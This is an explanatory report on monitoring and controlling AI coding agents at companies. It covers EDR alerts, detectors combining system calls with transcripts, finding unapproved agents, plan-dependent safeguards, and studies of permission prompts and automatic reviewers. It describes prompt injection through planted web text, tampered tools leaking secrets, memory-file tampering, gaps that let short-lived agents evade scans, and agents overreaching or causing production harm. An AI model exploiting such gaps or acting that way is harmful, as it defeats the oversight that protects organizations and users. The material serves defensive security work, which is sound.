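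Elastic instead uses process ancestry to draw attention to agents. detection.fyi's *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant* reproduces a rule that assigns a risk score of 99 to endpoint alerts from AI tools and the programs they launch. The rule's notes say that builds and package installations can trigger it, and suggest excluding specific rules or command patterns known to be safe. In its account of the Mac, Elastic advises analysts not to close an alert just because Claude or Cursor is in the chain of programs. It treats launching other programs as background information until secrets, tunnels or persistence appear.

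### Adding a record of what the user asked

Tuning can't supply information that the sensor never collected. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, express this limit mathematically for an agent's own memory, instruction and configuration files. For a file *R*, let *A(R)* be the changes an attacker could induce and *L(R)* the legitimate ones. Let *π(x)* be what the detector receives about a change *x*, such as the account, the file and the type of operation. The problem arises when

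*π(a) = π(l)* for some *a* in *A(R)* and some *l* in *L(R)*.

A detector that works only from *π* must flag both the attack *a* and the legitimate change *l*, or neither. The altered memory file on Elastic's Mac may be an example, since the record would look much the same whether the agent was saving a useful note or following a planted instruction.

Chen and colleagues tested operating-system defences on Linux with four kinds of agent work. Broad detectors flagged much of the legitimate activity, while more selective ones covered only some of the attacks. The operating system could record which program had changed a file, but generic detectors lacked the context to judge whether the change was appropriate.

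An agent's own logs can help explain an endpoint alert. The Codex logs that OpenAI collects include the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use and the connections that the network proxy allowed or refused. When an endpoint alert flags unusual activity by Codex, an AI triage agent searches these logs for the original request and the steps that followed. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate.

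Such a log could have helped explain the tunnel on the Mac. A prompt asking Claude Code to publish the dashboard would have supported the innocent explanation. If the agent had opened the tunnel just after reading a web page that contained instructions to do so, prompt injection would have been more likely.

OpenAI gives no figures for how often its triage agent is right or how much work it saves. The method also depends on a log that the agent's own software writes. A tampered extension might not write one, and finding unapproved agents is a separate problem. Even an accurate log may show only that the agent ran `npm test`, while the EDR record shows which programs the tests launched. Companies that collect prompts also have to protect them, because developers sometimes paste secrets into their prompts.

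EDR vendors now sell products that collect some of this information. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) says that most risky AI use happens where traditional controls can't see the prompt or the tool call. SentinelOne's product chief makes a similar argument in an interview, *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'* (Alspach, 2026). Both companies have a product to promote, but Elastic's difficulty with the Mac supports the basic point.

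### Do combined records catch more attacks?

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Amazon Web Services and the University of Georgia, tested the combination directly in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code in Linux containers, some with attacks and some without. They kept the system calls (programs' requests to the kernel), the agent's transcript and its list of available tools.

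The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random session with an attack above a random session without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The default rules of Falco, an open-source detection program for Linux, scored 0.565 and 0.572 in the two evaluations. The other ten detectors, which included statistical models and language models, did much better. When they had examples of every attack type, all ten did best with both kinds of evidence, and seven still did when the researchers withheld examples of the type being tested.

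The benefit depended on the attack, as these average scores across the ten detectors show:

| Attack | Transcript and tool list | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Copying secrets into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Planting text in retrieved material | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

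When a tampered tool copied secrets into a log, the transcript showed neither the reading nor the copying, so the system calls were far more useful. The transcript was better when planted text changed the agent's answer, which could happen without any unusual system calls. More evidence didn't always help, since the highest score on withheld attack types, 0.922, came from a language model that received only system calls.

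These results may not apply to company laptops. King and colleagues exclude agents inside editors and desktop apps, which many developers use. They wrote the attacks themselves, and the detectors examined only completed sessions. Falco's rules are designed mainly for servers, so its near-chance score is weak evidence of how well commercial EDR works on Windows or macOS.

A detector with a good score can also raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions. If 10 of every 100,000 sessions contain an attack, it will catch 9 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. To do this calculation for real laptops, a security team would need to know what share of attacks its EDR product catches and what share of clean agent sessions it flags. Sophos, Elastic, Intezer and OpenAI give neither number in their accounts.

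## Can an organization find the agents it has not approved?

On a managed laptop, an organization can usually find a well-known agent that an employee installed in the ordinary way. Agents that employees write themselves and agents that run only briefly are much harder to find. EDR records may contain traces of both, but someone still has to recognize that the program is an agent.

### Why inventories and network logs miss agents

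Many companies keep a software inventory, which a security product builds from each machine's registry and disk. The inventory lists products that have an installer or keep files in known places, so if a developer writes an agent as a short Python script, it shows only Python. It also does not show whether anyone uses the listed software.

Canale and Soulis compared the traces left by Claude Code and a homemade agent on the same workstation. For Claude Code, they found the program itself, the shells it had started, a connection to Anthropic, installed packages, settings folders and a session history. For the homemade agent, they found only a connection and a shell, which last only while the program runs.

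Network logs are the other common source. The State University of New York's *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026) describes how staff can use them. They filter a Cloudflare dashboard of online services by the types "Artificial Intelligence" and "MCP Servers", which helps them identify the AI services in use, who uses them and how much data goes to and from them.

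Monitoring network traffic works better for finding chatbots used in a browser than for finding agents. An ordinary network log does not show which program opened a connection, so an unapproved script looks the same as an approved app that calls the same provider. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, and a recent standard called Encrypted Client Hello can also hide the server's name. The IP address may not identify the provider either, because many AI providers use content-delivery networks, which serve unrelated websites from the same addresses.

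Some traffic never reaches the company's logs. A laptop at home bypasses the office network unless it has software that routes its traffic through a company service. An agent doesn't need an outside connection to use a model stored on the laptop.

### Two programs with the same behaviour

A company could instead try to detect agents by their behaviour. Canale and Soulis claim, based on a short formal argument, that behaviour alone is not enough to tell an agent from ordinary developer software.

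They divide what a detector can observe about a program *p* into its behaviour, *β(p)*, and its identity, *ι(p)*. Behaviour includes the kinds of programs it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Identity includes the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins when

*β(a) = β(b)* and *ι(a) ≠ ι(b)*.

If an agent *a* and a program *b* that is not an agent have the same *β*, a detector *f* that uses only *β* receives the same input for both, so *f(a) = f(b)*. The detector must either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the other program.

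It is easy to construct an ordinary script with the same pattern of processes and connections as an agent. For example, if a script polls a model and passes commands to a shell, replacing the model's address with that of the Python package index produces an ordinary automation script with the same pattern. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about file changes, but a detector on the laptop can often tell these two scripts apart by obtaining the name of the remote service.

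The argument covers only programs whose behaviour matches exactly. Real agents may differ from real automation in finer details, such as the rhythm in which a model streams its answer or the delay before the next command. Canale and Soulis accept that a detector using such timing might separate the two. They cite AgentPrint, which Yixiang Zhang and colleagues (2025) used to identify agents from encrypted traffic. It achieved an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. This analysis requires recording traffic on the network and does not identify the program or user on the laptop.

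### A test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program that looks for agents by both behaviour and identity. It checks whether a program is connecting to a known model service, using a list of 184 service names and address ranges, and whether that program has started a shell. It also looks for 39 known tools in installed software, settings files and Windows' records of recently run programs.

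For their test, the researchers wrote 12 synthetic agents. Most kept a shell open to run harmless commands and contacted a real AI provider with an invalid key, so no model answered. They also included three AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as an MCP server, and nine harmless workloads. Three of the workloads closely matched the agents' behaviour, five were ordinary developer tasks such as `npm install`, and one was a loop of Git commands that an earlier version of Agent Detector had wrongly flagged.

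The whole set was run five times on one workstation under an ordinary user account. The comparison methods were a list of known program names and two behavioural rules. The broader rule flags any program that has started a shell and has a connection on the port normally used for secure web traffic. The narrower rule also requires the program to be a language runtime, such as Python or Node.js. The table counts what each method flagged in most of the five runs.

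| Method | Agents (of 12) | AI components (of 3) | Harmless workloads (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrower behavioural rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. They also missed an agent that used a local model and one that controlled a browser without starting a shell. On the workstation, the broader rule flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer.

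Agent Detector's perfect row overstates how well it would do in a company. It found ten of the agents in every run and the other two in three runs out of five. When the researchers repeated the test as an administrator, it found 11 of the 12. They had also corrected two faults that earlier versions had shown on the same set, so those cases no longer test how it handles something new. The test also included only nine harmless workloads. Even if they were a random sample of developers' work, zero false alarms in nine would be compatible with a true rate of about one in three.

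The timing of the scans also favoured Agent Detector, because each scan came within seconds of an agent's start, whereas a company would run the tool once an hour. To test other moments, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that called its provider every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. They scanned it 40 times at random intervals. Agent Detector reported the agent in 15 of the 40 scans (38%), and the connection was open in only 18.

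How much this matters depends on how long the agent works. If each hourly scan independently had a 38% chance of finding a running agent, an agent that worked through eight scans would be missed by all of them about 2% of the time. A single ten-minute session would have about a 6% chance of being found.

Agent Detector also has limited time to identify a provider on a shared delivery network, because it relies on Windows' temporary record of the names the laptop has recently looked up. The researchers kept connections open to four such providers for six minutes, and after 295 seconds the detector could identify none of them. In one of three trials, it never identified the connection to OpenAI. Connections to Anthropic remain identifiable because the company publishes addresses reserved for its own service.

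Installed products leave other evidence, so these limits mainly affect homemade agents. Agent Detector also cannot detect agents that run in a virtual machine or entirely in a provider's cloud, and it can miss agents whose model service is not on its list. Canale and Soulis suggest that continuous logging could catch short sessions, for example with a rule that flags any program that looks up a model service and then starts a shell. EDR products already collect similar records, but the researchers did not test such a rule.

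### What commercial products look for

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, an EDR product, detects agents that are on a list of supported products. The preview documentation lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and others, including desktop apps and VS Code extensions. Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type once, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one laptop appears as a single entry.

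Each entry shows the agent's version, its user, when Defender first detected it and any MCP servers Defender found. It also shows whether the agent approves actions automatically, which helps a security team find the riskier configurations. Analysts can search for agents on machines whose users have access to sensitive systems. However, Microsoft says that discovery does not include alerts for these agents, so someone has to check the inventory or run the searches.

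In an independent analysis, *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, Miller (2026) called the list of supported tools "quite short" in June but thought it covered what most organizations would want to find. Defender's discovery requires the Plan 2 licence and does not help companies that use another vendor's EDR.

The list of agents that Microsoft's tools can detect has grown quickly. In May, Microsoft (2026) started with OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and edit files, and promised support for Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent soon. A later Microsoft announcement put the number at more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS, although the preview documentation described agent discovery only on Windows. By November the number for Windows was 60, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026),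 which summarizes a report in the trade publication Dark Reading. A longer list finds more products, but it still can't match a homemade script, which has no product name.

Blocking has lagged behind discovery. When Microsoft first documented a Shadow AI page for administrators, the page could detect and block only OpenClaw, and only on Windows devices enrolled in Intune. A new block could take up to eight hours to reach those devices. Canale and Soulis found in early November that the page listed several more agents but could still block only one. Later that month, according to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft announced broader controls on unapproved agents.

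Another Microsoft product, Global Secure Access, inspects internet traffic. It requires a client on the laptop and permission to decrypt the traffic. Microsoft says the product can connect an agent's activity to a user, a device and a process, which is often impossible with ordinary network logs. It classifies agents as "managed" if they have been registered with Microsoft's identity service and as "shadow" otherwise. It could therefore classify an agent as "shadow" if a company has approved it but not registered it.

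Other vendors try to detect agents that are not on a list of finished products. CrowdStrike's *Secure Shadow AI at the Control Plane with Falcon for IT* (2026) describes an inventory that includes local model runtimes and libraries for building agents. This inventory could help a security team find a homemade agent, though an installed library does not prove that anyone has built one. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) said that another product, Falcon Guardian, finds "previously unknown" agents on Windows, macOS and Linux, but did not explain how or give test results.

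Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* argues that a fixed list of agents will miss the next popular one on the day it launches. The company instead uses a language model to identify agents in its software inventory, so it can find only those the inventory includes. Jamf offers a way to find AI tools, agents and local model runtimes on Macs through its device-management system.

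Canale and Soulis compared their approach with Defender's without running Defender on their test set, so their results cannot show which finds more agents or which raises fewer false alarms.

### How quickly unapproved tools could build up

An agent can leave behind scripts, scheduled jobs and MCP servers that nobody has approved. Some of these call a model themselves and could create more. Canale and Soulis model the total as

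*X(t+1) = (1 − d + s f) X(t) + r A(t)*

where:

- *X(t)* is the number of unapproved artifacts, such as scripts and automations, in month *t*.
- *d* is the share that disappears each month because the organization removes them or people abandon them.
- *f* is the share of artifacts that are themselves agentic.
- *s* is the number of new artifacts that each agentic artifact creates per month.
- *A(t)* is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent.
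- *r* is the number of artifacts that each of those employees creates per month with an agent.

The outcome depends on whether *s f* is larger than *d*. In the paper's illustration, each agent user creates half an artifact a month (*r* = 0.5), every employee eventually becomes an agent user, and *s f* = 0.10. If 5% of artifacts disappear each month (*d* = 0.05) while existing artifacts add 10%, the total grows without limit. This net 5% monthly growth alone would double the total in about 14 months.

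If *d* rises to 0.15, the total settles at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 artifacts per employee. At that point, the 1.5 artifacts per employee that disappear each month equal the 1 that existing artifacts create plus the 0.5 that the employee creates. The total is sensitive to the removal rate, and would settle at 25 if *d* were 0.12.

Nobody has measured these parameters for a real organization. Canale and Soulis chose the values as examples and know of no measurement of *s*, the parameter that most affects runaway growth. The model also assumes that artifacts can keep multiplying indefinitely, but a real company would run out of useful tasks, computing budget or staff attention. The model is therefore not evidence that any company is near the threshold.

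In the model, discovery matters even if growth is slow, because a company cannot remove a scheduled job it doesn't know about, although some jobs will fall out of use by themselves. Besides removing existing artifacts, a company can reduce the number of new ones by offering approved tools or restricting what agents may install.

### Informing users instead of blocking

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a window that lists the tool and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box before closing the window, which returns at each scan that still finds the agent. The company keeps a record of which version of the text the user accepted.

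Canale and Soulis chose notices over blocking because they expect most people to use these agents in good faith, often without knowing that a policy exists. A notice can direct them to an approved alternative. Companies that want to block an agent can already do so with application control or network rules, and the detector's findings can help them decide what to block. Canale and Soulis also argue that blocking drives people to tools the company cannot see, but they did not test this.

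The test included no employees responding to notices, so it provides no evidence that notices change what people do. People could easily start clicking through an hourly window without reading it, a risk the researchers acknowledge. A notice also does not stop a harmful action that occurs before the next scan. The acceptance record is weak evidence because it shows only that some program running under the user's account wrote it.

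### Privacy limits

A company that looks for agents is monitoring its employees' computers. Canale and Soulis discuss how European and French law apply to this monitoring, and the rules differ elsewhere.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting the data. The researchers think this will usually be the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems. Consent is rarely suitable because employees often can't freely refuse their employer, so clicking "I accept" on the notice does not count as valid consent. The employer must also tell staff about the collection, limit it to what is necessary, and carry out a formal impact assessment if it is likely to pose a high risk to their rights. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that hourly scans require such an assessment.

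French law requires employers to tell employees about a device before using it to collect personal information about them. In companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must also inform and consult the works council before introducing tools that can monitor staff activity. France's data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work.

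Agent Detector does not read prompts, conversations or the contents of files. It records that an access key exists, but not the key's value. But hourly reports that a tool is active show, over time, when a person uses it. Leaving out the person's name helps little, because a laptop usually has one user. A company therefore has to decide how long to keep the reports and who may search them.

Canale and Soulis recommend starting with a period in which the detector reports findings but shows no notices, so the company can measure false alarms without interrupting anyone. A French employer would still have to inform staff before that period began. The same would apply to Microsoft's local agent discovery, which runs without notifying users, according to deployment guidance the researchers cite. Tools that decrypt internet traffic raise a larger privacy question, because they can expose what employees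 send and receive as well as which agents they use.

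## How do procurement rules change which safeguards an agent has?

An approved agent's safeguards depend partly on how the company bought it. Two companies can run the same version of Claude Code with different central controls, audit records and data terms because one has a Team plan and the other pays for the model through Amazon's cloud. Purchasing decisions can also exclude some offices or job groups.

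### From request to approval

Companies organize approval differently, but a new agent usually has to go through several steps. The security team reviews what the agent can read and where it sends data. Legal and purchasing staff agree on a contract, which covers how long the supplier may keep the company's code and whether it may train models on that code. An administrator then assigns the developer a seat (a paid place on the company's plan), and the IT department adds the agent to the list of permitted tools.

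A developer who has installed Claude Code and can log in with a company account may still be blocked by the message "You haven't been added to your organization yet". Anthropic explains that this means their seat doesn't include Claude Code. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that every standard Team seat has included it since January 2026.

Some of the delay used to come from the supplier. Until 12 February 2026, a company had to buy an Enterprise plan through Anthropic's sales team. Since 14 July, administrators at organizations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, have been able to review the required agreement and turn on the matching configuration themselves. Neither change shortens a customer's own security and legal review, and Anthropic does not report how long those reviews take.

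An approval can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic lists more than 25 releases of Claude Code between 5 October and 10 November. One of them changed how Claude Code handles mods, which are extensions that alter how it works and that Claude can write during a session. In auto and bypass modes, Claude Code now turns on the mods Claude writes without asking the user, even if managed settings forbid commands outside the sandbox or lock the list of network destinations. A security team that finished its review in October would not have considered this change.

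### What each plan includes

Anthropic sells Claude Code to individuals on Pro, Max and Ultra plans and to organizations on Team and Enterprise plans. Several controls come only with the organizational plans, and some of the Enterprise controls launched in beta.

| Control | Pro, Max, Ultra | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings delivered from Anthropic's admin console | No | Yes | Yes |
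| Commitment not to train on code or prompts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Device check before someone steers a local session remotely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Roles that limit which features each group can use | No | No | Yes |
| Limits on models, set in the admin console | No | No | Yes |
| Activity records for outside security tools | No | No | Yes |
| Scanning of third-party skills and plugins | No | No | Yes |
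| HIPAA configuration | No | No | Yes |

An employer that reimburses staff for personal subscriptions instead of buying a Team plan has no admin console and no shared organization to which it can restrict logins. Whether Anthropic may train on the employer's code depends on each person's data settings. The login restrictions for Codex and VS Code also depend on a company workspace or organization.

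A policy set in the console for a Team or Enterprise organization also applies only to people who sign in to that organization. A developer who uses a personal account on a company laptop would not receive it. A policy that MDM delivers to the laptop would still apply, because Claude Code reads that policy from the machine.

Moving from Team to Enterprise mainly gives administrators finer control. For example, since 23 October they have been able to decide by role who can run Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud or control a local session remotely.

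New capabilities sometimes reach personal plans first. In March, Anthropic gave Pro and Max users a preview in which Claude could open files, run developer tools and click around the screen. A developer with a personal account could therefore have had an agent that was more capable than the company-approved one and wasn't subject to the company's console controls.

### Buying through a cloud provider

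A company can also pay for Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which may spare it from negotiating with a new supplier. The admin console requires a Team or Enterprise plan, so the company must instead deliver settings through MDM, a settings file or a Claude apps gateway, a server it runs between its developers and the model. Model restrictions set in Anthropic's console also do not apply to these sessions, so an administrator has to repeat them in managed settings.

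Anthropic recommends a gateway to companies that need a log of every request. Its own gateway records each request with the employee's company identity. However, sessions that go through a gateway are not eligible for the HIPAA configuration, so a hospital can't have both the gateway's log and the HIPAA configuration for the same session.

A gateway can also interfere with the automatic reviewer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can have the server review the agent's actions as part of its ordinary requests to the model. If a gateway drops the review results, Claude Code sends separate review requests instead. If the gateway cuts a response short or rewrites the results, Claude Code denies the action.

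A company's list of approved models also affects which safeguards its agents have. On the three big clouds, the automatic reviewer is available only in sessions that use newer models, such as Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7. If a company has approved only older models, its sessions start in Manual mode, in which the user answers the prompts. On Amazon's service, reviews can also keep failing until the company's account has access to the reviewing model. A purchasing team could easily overlook that model, since developers never select it for their own work.

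### How auto mode reached each plan

Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, reached customers at different times depending on their plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers, and Enterprise and API customers were to follow within days. Anthropic (2026) made it available to customers of the three cloud providers in the first week of June, if they opted in.

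On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Team administrators had a week to set a different default. Auto mode stayed opt-in on Enterprise plans, the API and cloud platforms to give administrators time to review the change, but Anthropic planned to make it the default there too within about a month.

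The change took longer than that. In late September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise. The default changed with version 2.1.283, which was out by 6 October. Enterprise administrators therefore had roughly seven to nine weeks from the announcement to try the reviewer on a few machines, specify which company systems it should trust, add actions it must never approve, or turn it off.

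Enterprise users could choose auto mode during those weeks unless an administrator had disabled it. Those who never changed the setting kept answering permission prompts. Enterprise customers who used auto mode kept paying for the reviewer's extra tokens, a charge that Anthropic had dropped for Pro, Max, Ultra and Team. The delay made users less safe only if the reviewer stops more dangerous commands than people do, which Anthropic reports it did in its own tests.

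Interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan and provider, except in organizations with the HIPAA configuration. Those organizations' sessions start in Manual mode, although users can switch. In recent versions, runs with no user present also start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action that would need approval unless the company has arranged another way to approve it. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, and said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

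A company that prefers prompts could keep its laptops on a version older than 2.1.283, but it would miss that version's fix for discarded sandbox settings. It's safer to update and set `disableAutoMode` in the policy, since only that setting prevents developers from turning on auto mode. The `defaultMode` setting controls only the mode in which a session starts. A developer in Manual mode can still switch with a keystroke, and the prompt for a shell command may include an option that both approves the command and turns on auto mode.

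### Access by job and location

Companies can also approve an agent for only some employees. Bloomberg's *Goldman Restricts Traders and Bankers From Using Some AI Tools* (November 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had limited Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools to its engineers. According to State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026), which summarizes the Bloomberg report, the bank updated its internal guidance in October. Strats, who work across trading, quantitative research and software engineering, kept access. About 12,000 of Goldman's roughly 47,000 staff are engineers.

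Traders and bankers had used the tools to follow clients' trading, model market moves and prepare reports and charts. As recently as July, Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, had praised tools that non-technical staff built with AI and passed to engineers to improve.

Goldman made the change after a review of productivity and risk concerns. It is unclear from this explanation which risks were involved, or whether the controls on traders' laptops affected the decision. A spokesperson said the bank makes certain AI tools available to staff "to determine the best ...".

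The restriction applies to outside agents that can write and run code on their own. Traders and bankers can still use Goldman's in-house assistant, which according to Fortune (2025) gives staff access to several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Goldman still works with Anthropic, whose engineers spent six months at the bank helping to build Claude-based agents for trade accounting and client onboarding. Goldman's engineering teams run those agents.

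Goldman had already restricted Claude by location in April, when its Hong Kong employees lost access to it on the bank's internal AI platform. The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says* cites a Financial Times report that Goldman consulted Anthropic, then interpreted its contract strictly and concluded that these employees should not use any Anthropic product. They could still use ChatGPT and Gemini. In June, JPMorgan removed Claude from its approved list for Hong Kong.

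JPMorgan may have a stricter rule about agents in general. According to 商傳媒's *高盛收緊AI工具使用規範 金融業 AI 運用趨謹慎* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of foreign reports, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of "rogue agents" in October and said the bank does not allow internal use of outside AI agents. The summary does not define an outside agent, and it mentions the remark alongside other banks' limits on agents that access customers' accounts, so it is weak evidence that JPMorgan bans coding agents.

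Garner Health took the opposite approach to Goldman. According to Anthropic, Garner used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and its development process no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands. Anthropic presents this as a customer success but gives no figures for harmful actions at Garner before or after the change.

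## Do permission prompts stop dangerous actions?

A permission prompt can stop a dangerous action only if the user reads the request, understands what the action will do and is willing to refuse. Asking a person can help because they often know things the agent doesn't, such as that a database with "test" in its name is shared with another team. But developers who see many prompts often stop reading them, and the text of a command may not reveal its effects. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 testers, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, while an automatic reviewer blocked most of them.

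### Why people approve without reading

People respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence, which is called habituation. For example, they pay less attention to browser security warnings the more of them they see. Researchers call this effect approval fatigue when it involves agents. An agent may ask for permission dozens of times in a session. Nearly every request is harmless, and each one interrupts the developer's work.

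Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 respondents who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, though the true share is probably higher because these answers are self-reported.

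Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

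In the survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives little reason to expect warnings alone to help.

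Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation as it happens, which a one-time survey can't show. In *Habituation at the Gate*, they followed 400 people on GitHub who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last. The researchers could not rule out that the agents' code had improved, which would justify more approvals. The findings also may not apply to permission prompts, because reviewing a finished change is slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt.

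Even an attentive user may lack the information to decide whether to approve a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which, like `npm test`, runs whatever the project defines. It can remove temporary build files in one project and the source code in another. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some involved both.

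### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reported 93%. Users approve only 61% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests deserve approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's own traffic but refused 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design.

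Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used it or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Most of these rules seem to be broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python or Node.js, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run any code it receives. OpenAI found that "a sizable minority" of its own staff let Codex run every command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. These developers still see prompts for other actions, so they may not realize how much they have already approved.

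### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those that auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, made on the same commands.

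| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same regardless of session length. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so they would have added little as a second check.

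Anthropic published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans, so it had an interest in showing a large gap. The design also favours auto mode in some ways, because testers had no code or customers of their own to protect and may have assumed that commands in a test environment couldn't do much damage. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, but a developer with access to a real production database has a stronger reason to read the prompt. Developers would therefore probably refuse such a command on their own systems more than 13.6% of the time.

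Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, and the fall from 17% to 5% would partly reflect differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in this experiment either, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

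People did much better in an independent, preregistered experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated personal assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve or deny each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

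Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The results fit the idea that people judge requests better when prompts are few and clear, but neither experiment varied these features separately.

Results from Yan's other two groups suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. For one group, a model automatically allowed eight safe actions and left the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than people who answered all 18 prompts. The other group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach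 they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It began with sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database.

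Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Then about 6 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions would be flagged and include serious harm, which would reverse the result. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

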